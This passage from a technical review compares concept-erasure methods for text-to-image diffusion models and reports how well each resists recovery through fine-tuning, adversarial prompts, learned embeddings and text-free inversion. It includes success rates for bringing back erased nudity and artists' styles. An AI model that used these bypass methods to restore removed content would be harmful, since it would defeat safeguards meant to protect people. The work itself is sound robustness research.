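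Training on one phrase therefore changes the response to another only as far as their vectors overlap. In the layers that ESD-u edits, the inputs are image features instead of word vectors. Images of a golf club on a lawn and a golf ball on a lawn presumably share many of these features, including the grass, the light and the smooth white surfaces, so training on the first could easily undo a change meant for the second. Text vectors overlap too, so cross-attention edits could also be undone this way. None of these studies tested this explanation by measuring the overlap in each kind of layer.

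Suriyakumar and colleagues develop a similar idea mathematically for a simplified, linear diffusion model. They derive a lower bound on how strongly further training pushes the model back towards the erased concept:

$$\|P_C \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t\|_F \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \lambda_{\min}(P_S P_C P_S)$$

The projection $P_C$ picks out the directions that belong to the erased concept, $P_S$ picks out those that the new training data affects, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of signal left at noise level $t$. They conclude that some revival is inevitable whenever the two sets of directions overlap, but the bound doesn't prove this. Since $\gamma$ is the smallest eigenvalue, it is zero whenever the new data affects even one direction unrelated to the concept, and the bound then guarantees only that the push is at least zero. Overlap is still worth looking for.

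### Does cross-attention editing generally last longer?

The same study provides the best further evidence that the choice of edited part affects recovery. Suriyakumar and colleagues used ESD to erase a celebrity and, separately, Iron Man, training either the whole denoiser, only cross-attention, or everything except cross-attention. They then trained the models further and found that editing cross-attention had contributed most to preventing recovery, while editing the whole denoiser helped only marginally more. Aladawi and colleagues, who tested different concepts, also found that ESD-x, which edits cross-attention, resisted recovery better than ESD-u, which edits the other layers.

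Comparisons between methods are less consistent. In George and colleagues' golf ball test, the two cross-attention erasers, UCE and MACE, held up better. Over all ten stages of training, scores rose from 1% to 11% for UCE and from 0% to 15% for MACE, compared with 0% to 54% for ESD-u and 0% to 46% for SalUn, which can edit the whole denoiser. For nudity, however, the share of MACE's images in which a detector found nudity rose from 16% to 70%. George and colleagues still list MACE as not revived because its CLIP score never came close enough to the original model's, but it would be a mistake to call the edit stable with a detection rate that high.

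Cross-attention erasers can also differ enormously from one another. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased 100 celebrities and then trained the models on pictures of other celebrities:

| Eraser | Celebrities, before and after training | Three object classes, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% |

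The researchers appear to have used the cross-attention version of ESD here. If so, ESD and UCE both edited cross-attention, but further training undid nearly all of ESD's erasure and almost none of UCE's. The researchers suspect that UCE's edit lasts better because it calculates the new weights directly instead of reaching them by gradient training. UCE may also have lasted better because it changed the weights more. They don't report a version of ESD that changes the weights as much as UCE does, so we can't choose between these explanations. Either way, ESD-x's advantage over ESD-u doesn't show that cross-attention edits in general survive further training.

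We also don't know how well the newest methods would resist recovery by fine-tuning. The AVCE paper says this was not tested, and none of the seven attacks on VisualErase changes the weights. Both methods edit self-attention, which works on image features, so if the overlap explanation is right, fine-tuning could undo that part of the edit first.

### Training that aims at the erased concept

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tried to restore ten object classes that ESD and UCE had erased. Their first method reverses ESD's training objective, so the model learns to move towards the concept's name instead of away from it. The second is DreamBooth, which teaches a generator a new subject from example pictures. Each method took less than seven minutes on one graphics card in a timing test on a single object.

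| Eraser | Before | After reversed ESD training | Recovered share | After DreamBooth | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 77% | 47.0% | 47% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 42% | 58.3% | 53% |

The unedited model scored 74.9%, so reversed training completely restored the objects that ESD had erased. The paper's text gives UCE's average after reversed training as 59.03%, but the ten class scores average 48.8%, as in the table.

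ESD was easier to undo with its own objective in reverse, while UCE was slightly easier to undo with DreamBooth. Liu and Zhang don't say whether they used ESD-x or ESD-u, so these results can't show which layers are safer to edit. Which method was easier to undo also depended on the kind of training, so we should be cautious about ranking edit locations from a single retraining test.

DreamBooth and reversed training also give the model much more information about the erased concept than pictures of golf clubs do. DreamBooth trains the model on examples of the erased object. Reversed training needs a target that contains the concept. That target presumably comes from the original model, because an ESD model's response to the concept's name already points away from the concept, and amplifying that response would only erase the concept further. High scores may therefore reflect relearning as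 well as surviving knowledge, and Liu and Zhang had no control model that had never learned the objects.

A low score is no easier to interpret. The UCE model still generated a golf ball for 68.5% of prompts before DreamBooth but only 15.0% afterwards, even though DreamBooth had just trained it on pictures of golf balls.

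## The text encoder against the denoiser

AdvUnlearn provides the main evidence that editing the text encoder works better than editing the denoiser. Zhang and colleagues designed it to withstand attacks like their own UnlearnDiffAtk, and compared using it on the text encoder and on the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The encoder version resisted adversarial words far better, with almost the same image quality. It is less clear whether editing the encoder caused the improvement, because AdvUnlearn's training method is also unusual.

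### How AdvUnlearn trains

The method borrows adversarial training from image classification, where developers train a classifier on inputs altered to fool it. Each of AdvUnlearn's 1,000 training steps has two parts. An inner search finds an input that gets the concept out of the current model, and an outer step then erases the concept for that input:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{ESD}(\theta, c_{adv}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{c}}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde{c}) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\tilde{c})\|_2^2\right]$$

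$$\text{where}\quad c_{adv} = \arg\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c') - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)\|_2^2\right]$$

The second line is the inner search, which uses P4D's objective with $c$ as the concept's name. The outer step applies the ESD loss to the result and adds a penalty, weighted by $\gamma$, for changing the model's predictions on a set of prompts $\tilde{c}$ that it should still handle normally. In the encoder version, $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights, and gradients reach them through a frozen denoiser.

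In Zhang and colleagues' method, the adversarial prompt $c_{adv}$ is a free vector, rather than real words, followed by the concept's name. The inner search adjusts this vector, starting from a new random point each time. The prompts to keep are 243 short captions that name everyday objects. A language model first removed any that might bring up the erased concept.

The inner searches make training slow. Taking only one step in each search cut the time per training step from 79 seconds to 12, but raised the attack success rate for nudity from 21% to 29%.

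### The same method on two components

For the comparison, Zhang and colleagues erased nudity and attacked each model with UnlearnDiffAtk, using 142 prompts.

| Eraser | Part edited | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with the inner search but no penalty | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
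| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

The two AdvUnlearn models give the fairest comparison because their FID scores differ by only about half a point. The attack succeeded on 92 prompts against the denoiser version and 30 against the encoder version, a gap of 44 percentage points. The two ESD models differ even more in ASR, but the encoder version's FID of 59.10 means that the edit badly damaged the model's images in general.

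The gap remains after accounting for how well each erasure worked before the attack. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the denoiser version a baseline rate of about 15%, which makes its recovered share 58%. Zhang and colleagues don't report a baseline for the encoder version, but its recovered share is at most 21%, the value it would have if the baseline were zero.

Adversarial training did much less for the denoiser. Adding the inner search to ESD lowered the ASR by 30 points but made the pictures clearly worse. The penalty restored most of the quality but undid most of the drop in ASR, leaving AdvUnlearn only eight points better than plain ESD. When applied to the encoder, plain ESD reached an ASR of 3.52% without adversarial training. So editing the encoder may provide most of the resistance, while the penalty may reduce it somewhat to keep the pictures usable. We can't say how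 much adversarial training contributes without testing an encoder trained with the ESD loss and the penalty but no inner search.

An equal FID also doesn't guarantee that the two versions were equally well tuned. For the encoder version, changing only which prompts to preserve moved the ASR between 21% and 51%, while FID stayed between 18.85 and 19.34. The form of the inner search mattered almost as much. The ASR was 37% when the search's free vector replaced the concept's name instead of preceding it, and 45% when the vector was added to the name's own vectors. All of these encoder versions had a lower ASR than the denoiser version's 65%, which supports editing the encoder. But Zhang and colleagues don't report the same tuning for the denoiser, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

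FID could also miss the damage an encoder edit is most likely to do, which is to make the model produce realistic pictures that don't match their prompts. The encoder version's CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.290, but Zhang and colleagues give no CLIP score for the denoiser version.

### More layers, and other denoisers

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of the CLIP encoder's layers AdvUnlearn needs to edit. They started with the first layer and extended the edit towards the output. For nudity, resistance to the attack grew with each extension, and editing only the early layers wasn't enough. The CLIP score fell slightly as the edit grew. For objects and styles, editing the first layer alone gave satisfactory results.

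One reason may be that "Van Gogh" and "church" are names, so an early layer can recognize them almost word by word. A prompt can suggest nudity through several words about pose, clothing and setting, and only later layers have combined their meanings.

People can also move an edited encoder to another model, because it is a separate part. Zhang and colleagues put the Stable Diffusion 1.4 encoder trained with AdvUnlearn into three related models without further training. These included DreamShaper and Protogen, which are customised versions of Stable Diffusion.

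| Model | ASR, own encoder | ASR, AdvUnlearn encoder | FID, own and AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 → 19.27 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 → 24.47 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 → 27.40 |

The edited encoder worked as well in Stable Diffusion 1.5 as in 1.4, the model it came from. It removed about half of the successful attacks in Protogen and only a third in DreamShaper. Training had tested the encoder's output on only one denoiser, and a denoiser with different training can evidently generate nudity from vectors that Stable Diffusion 1.4 turns into something else. This suggests that the encoder's output still carries some information about the concept, in a form that the original denoiser mostly doesn't use.

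### Learned words and stronger searches

AdvUnlearn's advantage shrinks when the attacker isn't limited to a few added words. Zhang and colleagues ran four attacks on its text-encoder version for six concepts. PEZ and PH2P use different objectives to search for a whole prompt of real words that describes a target picture.

| Erased concept | PEZ | PH2P | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
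| Nudity | 3.52% | 5.63% | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0% | 0% | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 2% | 4% | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 0% | 0% | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 0% | 2% | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 4% | 6% | 8% | 44% |

Concept inversion succeeded in 39.44% of nudity cases and in 24% to 48% of cases for Van Gogh's style and the objects. Its success rate was six times that of UnlearnDiffAtk for tench and 14 times for Van Gogh's style.

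The denoiser is unchanged, so it will still draw a church whenever the encoder's output falls in the range that produces churches. AdvUnlearn trains the encoder so that the concept's name no longer gives such an output, even when a prefix from the inner search comes before it. Other inputs still can, such as a learned word. Its vector doesn't have to match any real word's, so the optimiser can keep adjusting it until the encoder's output falls in that range.

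AdvUnlearn's inner search also uses free vectors, but training covers only a small part of the space because each search is short, starts from a random point and keeps the concept's name in the prompt. Concept inversion fits its vector to pictures of the concept and can reach a part of the space that no inner search explored.

The objection that a learned word might itself supply the concept matters much less here, because the original denoiser can already draw churches. The ASR measures how often the encoder fails to prevent it from doing so. But Zhang and colleagues report concept inversion only for the encoder version, so we don't know whether the 44-point gap between the components would hold under this attack.

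Attacks using real words can also succeed much more often than the table suggests. UnlearnDiffAtk adds its words at the front of the prompt, exactly where AdvUnlearn's inner search puts its free vector, so the standard test closely resembles the training. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) tests a different search called RECORD, which uses P4D's objective but replaces the whole prompt. RECORD keeps a new word only if it brings the edited model's response closer to the original's.

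| Concept | AdvUnlearn, before and after | Recovered share | ESD, before and after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 0.8% → 33.0% | 32% | 3.4% → 64.0% | 63% |
| Church | 1.6% → 57.0% | 56% | 20.2% → 75.2% | 69% |
| Parachute | 0.2% → 35.6% | 35% | 0.8% → 44.6% | 44% |
| Garbage truck | 0.2% → 50.0% | 50% | 6.2% → 38.8% | 35% |
| Nudity | 38.4% → 39.2% | 1% | 49.2% → 70.6% | 42% |

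AdvUnlearn still did better than ESD on four of the five concepts and worse on garbage trucks. For parachutes and churches, though, its recovered share was only 9 to 13 percentage points lower. In the same study, UnlearnDiffAtk reached only 0.2% to 2.8% against AdvUnlearn's style and object models, so its failure there is better evidence of a weak search than of a robust encoder.

The nudity figures are much less useful. Beerens and colleagues classified pictures with another diffusion model, which had to choose among a few fixed descriptions. That model found nudity in 38.4% of AdvUnlearn's pictures before any attack, whereas the detector that Zhang and colleagues used found it in only 21% after an attack.

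Beerens and colleagues also bypassed the encoder and optimised the vectors that it would normally send to the denoiser. Van Gogh's style then appeared in about 92% of pictures from the AdvUnlearn model. The researchers note that this is effectively an attack on the original Stable Diffusion, because the edited encoder is not used. The inversion in *TINA* also uses no text, so the encoder has no words to block. AdvUnlearn's protection therefore depends on the edited encoder staying in place.

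### Diff-Q and HiRM

Newer encoder edits help separate the effect of the encoder from that of adversarial training. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) tests an older encoder edit, Diff-QuickFix (Diff-Q), and introduces another, HiRM. Neither uses adversarial prompts in training.

Diff-Q relies on experiments that traced visual attributes to the first block of the CLIP encoder. It recalculates a single matrix in that block, the output projection of the self-attention layer, so that "Van Gogh" produces roughly what "painting" used to. Like UCE, it solves for the new weights directly.

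HiRM also changes only the first block, but it measures success at the last one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{HiRM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|h_t^{(L)} - a\,s_t\right\|^2$$

Here $h_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's output at token position $t$, $T$ is the number of positions, $s_t$ is the target vector and $a$ sets its size. HiRM-R uses random targets, while HiRM-S uses the output for a broader concept, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". Nudity has no obvious broader concept, so HiRM-S instead takes the output for a nudity prompt and subtracts the concept direction that Ring-A-Bell would add.

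Lee and colleagues trained every eraser on the same list of nudity terms. The Ring-A-Bell column gives results for one of their three prompt sets.

| Eraser | Part edited | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, Ring-A-Bell | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 78.17% | 95.79% | 0.315 |
| Diff-Q | One matrix in the encoder's first block | 53.52% | 6.32% | 0.289 |
| HiRM-R | Encoder's first block | 22.54% | 0.00% | 0.304 |
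| HiRM-S | Encoder's first block | 19.01% | 1.05% | 0.306 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 74.65% | 78.95% | 0.313 |
| EraseDiff | Denoiser | 18.31% | 2.11% | 0.307 |

Diff-Q shows that editing the text encoder isn't enough to keep an erased concept from being recovered. It seemed to resist Ring-A-Bell well, but Ring-A-Bell creates its prompts with the standard encoder. UnlearnDiffAtk searches with the edited encoder, and it succeeded more than half the time. Diff-Q also had the lowest CLIP score in the table, so it damaged the model without making it much more resistant.

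HiRM's results suggest that adversarial training isn't necessary either. HiRM doesn't search for adversarial inputs, yet its attack success rate was about a quarter of the unedited model's, close to the roughly one-fifth reported in the original AdvUnlearn study. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted nudity differently.

The location of the loss seems to explain part of the difference between HiRM and Diff-Q. Lee and colleagues kept the edit in the first block and moved HiRM-R's loss to different depths. With the loss at the first block's own output, the model produced nudity for only 0.75% of a set of risky prompts, but its CLIP score fell to 0.187. With the loss at the last block, the nudity rate was 2.47% and the CLIP score was 0.301. Early layers hold features that many concepts share, so directly scrambling them damages almost everything. A loss at the last block allows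 training to change the first block in ways that mainly affect the final representation of nudity.

This seems to conflict with AdvUnlearn's result that editing only early layers doesn't protect against nudity attacks. The difference may come from training, since HiRM used a list of nudity terms and a higher learning rate for nudity, and didn't penalize changes to other prompts. The number of edited layers doesn't determine how well an encoder edit resists attack.

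The table also gives reason for caution about the opposite argument, because EraseDiff, which edits the denoiser, matched HiRM-S on both UnlearnDiffAtk and CLIP score. That result may not hold for other versions of EraseDiff, since the nudity model that Zhang and colleagues tested produced similar images whatever the prompt.

### TEA

Farashah and colleagues' method, TEA, gets a similar result in a different way. It trains the encoder on 250 prompts that contain the concept, each paired with a harmless counterpart. A small classifier learns to predict from the encoder's output which kind of prompt a token came from, and the encoder learns to fool it. A second loss keeps the output for the harmless prompts close to the original. The classifier acts as an adversary in this training, but it doesn't search for prompts that recover the concept.

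The idea comes with a bound. Suppose $R_{con}$ is how often the edited model draws the concept from prompts that ask for it, and $R_{safe}$ is how often it does so from harmless ones. Then

$$R_{con} \le R_{safe} + \sup_{\eta}\left|\Pr_{con}[\eta = 1] - \Pr_{safe}[\eta = 1]\right|$$

The last term is the largest difference that any classifier $\eta$ from a suitable set can find between the encoder's outputs for the two kinds of prompts. If no classifier can tell the outputs apart, the frozen denoiser can't treat them differently either. But the bound concerns the average over prompts like those in the two sets, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who looks for a single unusual prompt.

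TEA resisted prompt attacks about as well as AdvUnlearn. Over three collections of ready-made adversarial prompts for nudity, its average ASR was 1.14%, against 1.38% for AdvUnlearn. TEA also had a higher CLIP score (0.307 against 0.292) and trained in about five seconds instead of 15 hours. Ready-made prompts are an easy test for an edited encoder, but the results were also close when UnlearnDiffAtk searched for prompts against each model directly. On the models with ten erased celebrities, the attack succeeded on 4% of images against TEA, one image fewer than against AdvUnlearn.

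Training details still matter. When Farashah and colleagues applied the classifier only to the tokens that name the concept, the average ASR rose from 1.14% to 11.76%. Self-attention had already copied information about the concept into the vectors for later words, where the denoiser could still use it. An edit that targets only the words naming a concept therefore leaves information about it elsewhere in the encoded prompt.

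Neither TEA's tests nor HiRM's include concept inversion, the attack that exposed the limits of AdvUnlearn. Farashah and colleagues also exclude attackers who change the model's weights. So the newer methods show that an encoder edit can resist adversarial words without adversarial training, but we don't know whether they would resist a learned word any better than AdvUnlearn does.

### Moving the newer encoders to FLUX

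FLUX processes each prompt with two encoders, CLIP and a larger language model called T5. Lee and colleagues replaced only the CLIP encoder with HiRM-R's version. On one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts, the nudity rate fell from 88.42% to 37.89%, with no change in CLIP score. Diff-Q's encoder lowered it only to 57.89%. The unmodified T5 encoder probably limited the effect in both cases.

Farashah and colleagues replaced both encoders with ones that TEA had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5. In their Ring-A-Bell test, the rate fell from 72.15% to 48.10%. Much of the remaining rate came from false positives by the detector, NudeNet, which flagged bare shoulders and midriffs on clothed people. When measured with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge image safety, the rate fell from 46.84% to 16.46%. The two studies used different prompts and detector settings, so we can't tell whether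 editing T5 as well caused the difference in their results.

The FLUX tests also included models with both parts edited. On the same Ring-A-Bell prompts, Ablating Concepts, trained on FLUX's denoiser, had a rate of 11.58%, well below HiRM-R's 37.89%. Adding HiRM-R's encoder to Ablating Concepts lowered its rate to 3.16%. The same addition cut the rate for ESD from 41.05% to 12.63%, and for EraseAnything, an eraser designed for FLUX, from 29.47% to 3.16%. The encoder and denoiser edits evidently block partly different prompts. On another set of adversarial prompts, however, the combination with Ablating Concepts did slightly worse than the denoiser edit alone, at 4.40% against 3.20%.

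### A different target for the denoiser

The strongest evidence against a built-in advantage for the encoder comes from AEGIS. Li and colleagues argue that denoiser erasers fail because they target the wrong point. ESD pushes the model away from its response to one word, such as "nudity". The original model's response to "naked" is close to its response to "nudity", but its responses to "sexual" and "erotic" are further away. ESD changed those two much less, so an adversarial prompt can use what remains of them.

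AEGIS searches for a better point to push away from. It looks for a vector $c'$ that makes the original model's prediction resemble two things at once, namely the original model's response to the concept's name and the edited model's current response to it. The ESD loss then uses $c'$ in place of the name when it calculates its target. Li and colleagues first tried this change on its own, keeping all the edits in the denoiser:

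| Eraser on the denoiser | Baseline rate | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.42% | 76.05% | 70% |
| ESD with the new target | 6.38% | 26.06% | 21% |
| AdvUnlearn | 15.45% | 64.79% | 58% |
| AdvUnlearn with the new target | 1.41% | 5.63% | 4% |

Changing the target lowered AdvUnlearn's ASR by 59 percentage points, more than the 44-point reduction Zhang and colleagues got by moving the edit to the encoder. Even without adversarial prompts in training, ESD with the new target came within five points of AdvUnlearn's encoder version. Adding the adversarial prompts improved the result much further, so they can help a denoiser edit once it has a suitable target.

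The full AEGIS method also penalises changes to the weights when they get in the way of keeping the original model's abilities. Its ASR was 8.45% under UnlearnDiffAtk, at an FID of 17.43 and a CLIP score of 0.303. AdvUnlearn's encoder version had 21.13%, 19.34 and 0.290. Under P4D the rates were 12.06% and 19.72%. (AEGIS's own table makes AdvUnlearn's denoiser version look less damaged than Zhang and colleagues found it, because it pairs that version's ASR with the encoder version's FID.)

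A denoiser edit can therefore beat AdvUnlearn's encoder edit on both resistance to adversarial words and image quality. The 44-point gap applies to AdvUnlearn's original loss, but not to a denoiser eraser with a better target. The main AEGIS tests used only prompt attacks, so they don't show how the edited denoiser would respond to a learned word.

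## Recovery without adversarial text: what remains in the denoiser

Neither prompt-based attacks nor ordinary testing can easily show whether a denoiser has lost a concept or can still draw it but no longer does when prompted. If someone erases "dog", asks for a dog and gets a well-drawn picture of something else, the model may have lost dogs altogether or may only have stopped responding to the word. The picture's quality doesn't settle the question, because a diffusion model draws a sensible picture even when the prompt is a string of random letters.

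*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls these two possibilities avoidance and destruction. Avoidance means the prompt no longer leads to the concept but the model could still generate it, while destruction means the model can no longer generate it from any input.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasers on ten kinds of object and three artists' styles. Three were UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u. Of the other four, RECE repeats a UCE-like edit for vectors that would still bring the concept back, and gradient ascent trains the denoiser to make the concept less likely. Task Vector first trains the denoiser to draw the concept more readily, then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO, by Srivatsan and colleagues, alternates between searching for inputs that revive the concept and erasing it again. It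 ends with fine-tuning that should make the erasure robust without harming other images.

Two of the tests try to recover the erased concept without searching for adversarial text. In the completion test, the original model runs the first tenth or fifth of the denoising steps and the erased model finishes the picture. In the noise test, the sampler adds extra random noise after every step, so it passes through a wider range of half-finished pictures. The researchers repeat this several times and keep the picture that best matches the concept's name. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier found the erased concept.

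| Eraser | Plain prompt | Learned word | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion, from a tenth | Completion, from a fifth | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
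| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

Lu and colleagues place UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u on the avoidance side and gradient ascent on the destruction side. The other methods gave mixed results. RECE resisted UnlearnDiffAtk but not a learned word. STEREO resisted both, yet the concept often returned when the original model had done a fifth of the denoising. Task Vector also resisted learned words, but when the researchers masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, it filled the gap with a recognisable continuation. Even gradient ascent doesn't fully fit the destruction side, because added noise brought back a church that a learned word and UnlearnDiffAtk had both failed to recover.

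The study also compares ESD-x and ESD-u under matched conditions, which the earlier work on learned words did not do. ESD-u did better in every column. Its recovered share under a learned word was 31%, compared with 65% for ESD-x. A longer head start from the original model raised the recovered share by 17 percentage points for ESD-x and by four for ESD-u. General damage doesn't explain the gap between the variants, since they did almost equally well on unrelated concepts (71.3% for ESD-x and 70.4% for ESD-u).

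The size of the gap is less certain. Pham and colleagues had recovered 60% with learned words from their own ESD-u models, using nine of these ten object classes and one other. Recovery can therefore differ almost as much between two sets of ESD-u models as it does here between ESD-u and ESD-x. The gap's consistent direction across the tests is better evidence that editing outside cross-attention makes recovery harder.

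The ESD-u model still drew the concept in more than a quarter of cases with added noise, so ESD-u can't be said to destroy the concept. On the masked pictures, though, it looked more thorough than gradient ascent. The CLIP similarity between the filled-in region and the concept was 23.9 for ESD-u, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 26.8 for ESD-x and 29.5 for the unedited model. The classifier was little use here because it also saw the unmasked part of the picture, and it found the concept at least 61% of the time for every eraser. A method can evidently damage some of what the denoiser needs for a concept and leave the rest, which a division into two types doesn't capture well.

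Lu and colleagues also looked at what each model draws in place of the concept. They expected a model that had lost the concept to consistently draw the nearest thing it still could, and a model that avoided it to produce varied pictures. Gradient ascent and Task Vector did produce consistent substitutes, while both ESD variants produced varied ones. But ESD's training target is built around the prediction for an empty prompt, so ESD should produce varied pictures whether or not the concept survives. The researchers also say that avoidance can sometimes produce consistent substitutes.

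### Working backwards from a picture

Text-free inversion goes further than these tests by removing the concept's name altogether. *TINA* introduced this version in March 2026, and in August *TINA+*, from the same group, corrected a serious flaw in it.

The attack uses a deterministic sampler, so each starting noise leads to exactly one picture. The attacker takes a picture of the concept, made with the original model, and works backwards from its compressed form $z_0$ to a starting noise $z_T$. With an empty prompt, each backward step should satisfy

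$$z_t = C_1(t)\,z_{t-1} + C_2(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are fixed numbers that depend on the step. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides. The usual shortcut replaces it on the right with the grid from the previous step, $z_{t-1}$, but without a prompt to guide the predictions the small errors add up and the concept gets lost. TINA instead adjusts $z_t$ until the two sides agree. The same erased model then generates a picture from $z_T$, still with an empty prompt, and a detector looks for the concept.

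*TINA* treats a successful reconstruction as definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists, but the equation gives a reason to doubt this. It is the sampler's step rearranged, so if $z_t$ satisfies it exactly, the sampler will go from $z_t$ back to $z_{t-1}$ whatever the network's weights are. A perfect search would therefore return the target picture from any network for which the equation has a solution. The starting noise also has enough room to store the picture, since it and the compressed picture each have 16,384 numbers.

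*TINA+* tested this with a randomly initialised denoiser, which has learned no concepts. The original method recovered Van Gogh's style for 60% of the target pictures and Taylor Swift's face for 88%. STEREO's Van Gogh model had scored only 44% with the same method, so an untrained network appeared to retain Van Gogh's style better than a trained one.

The researchers traced the problem to the size of the numbers in the grid. As noise replaces the picture, the grid's squared length should follow

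$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2 = s_t\,\|z_0\|^2 + (1-s_t)\cdot 16{,}384$$

where $s_t$ is the share of the picture's signal still present. In the untrained network the length fell when it should have risen. The search had probably found something close to a faint copy of the picture, which the sampler then scaled back up. TINA+ adds a penalty when the length drops too far below the expected value. It also starts from a slightly noised version of the picture, because the first backward steps are unstable. That starting point alone reduced the untrained network's rates to 28% for Van Gogh and 60% for Taylor Swift, and adding the penalty brought both to zero.

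The corrected attack still works on erased models. For Van Gogh, its success rate was 60% against ESD, down from 70%, while the rates against AdvUnlearn and STEREO changed by only two percentage points. The earlier results on trained models don't seem to have depended much on the flaw. The attack also worked on PixArt, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. After the researchers erased parachutes from it with ESD, plain prompts never produced one, but text-free inversion did in 42 of 50 cases.

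*TINA+* offers a second kind of evidence, from the activity inside ESD models. It plots the noises found for tench, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks on a map that places similar items together. The noises were intermixed, but the activations they produced deep in the network formed four separate clusters. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each concept had its own erased model, so the clusters came from four networks with different weights. Running ordinary noise through the same four models would show how much of the separation comes from the weights.

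### Van Gogh under seven attacks

In October 2026, Xiang and colleagues compared ten models under seven attacks. MMA, the only attack not yet described, is another search for alternative prompts.

| Eraser | Plain prompt | PEZ | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion | Text-free inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 40% | 40% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
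| ESD | 2% | 2% | 0% | 6% | 30% | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10% | 0% | 2% | 6% | 54% | 56% | 18% | 70% |
| Ablating Concepts | 12% | 0% | 6% | 14% | 68% | 77% | 14% | 72% |
| MACE | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 42% | 56% | 26% | 72% |
| SPM | 42% | 5% | 14% | 48% | 78% | 88% | 36% | 74% |
| RECE | 18% | 0% | 14% | 20% | 62% | 64% | 40% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 44% | 68% |
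| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Against AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 2% of cases, concept inversion in 44% and text-free inversion in 68%. The edited text encoder is less able to block attacks that rely less on real words.

AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged, so its 68% is roughly what an unedited denoiser should score. The original model scores 76%, a difference of only four pictures out of 50. Forget-Me-Not, Ablating Concepts, MACE, SPM and RECE all score between 70% and 74%, so this test does not distinguish their edited denoisers from an unedited one.

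This isn't surprising for MACE, because an empty prompt bypasses nearly everything that its edit to the keys and values was designed to change. A high score shows that the layers MACE didn't edit still work.

ESD's 60% is lower, though the gap to AdvUnlearn is again four pictures and could be chance. STEREO's 46% is clearly below the unedited model's rate. The order is similar for objects, with average rates across the four classes in *TINA+* of 85% for AdvUnlearn, 78% for ESD and 72.5% for STEREO. But STEREO doesn't resist recovery for every concept. On its Taylor Swift model, Xiang and colleagues got 94% with text-free inversion and 0% with each of the six other attacks.

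Text-free inversion recovered nudity from the older erasers about as often as from the unedited model. By the stricter test for explicit nudity, the rates were 39.0% to 47.5% for the older erasers and 42.4% for the unedited model. VisualErase scored zero. AdvUnlearn again had a low rate under adversarial words (0.7% with UnlearnDiffAtk) but high rates under concept inversion (49.3%) and text-free inversion (44.9%). However, concept inversion reached only 3.5% on the unedited model, so that run probably went wrong, and the concept inversion figures for nudity are hard to use.

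### Training with and without a prompt

VisualErase, from the group behind text-free inversion, trains the denoiser on pairs of pictures. For Van Gogh, Xiang and colleagues took 100 pictures in the artist's style and used an image editor to make ten realistic versions of each, keeping the scene and layout. For nudity, they added clothing to 109 pictures, and for Taylor Swift, they replaced the face in 50.

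During training they mix noise into the original picture, $z^{src}$, and calculate which noise prediction would lead the denoiser to the edited version, $z^{ref}$:

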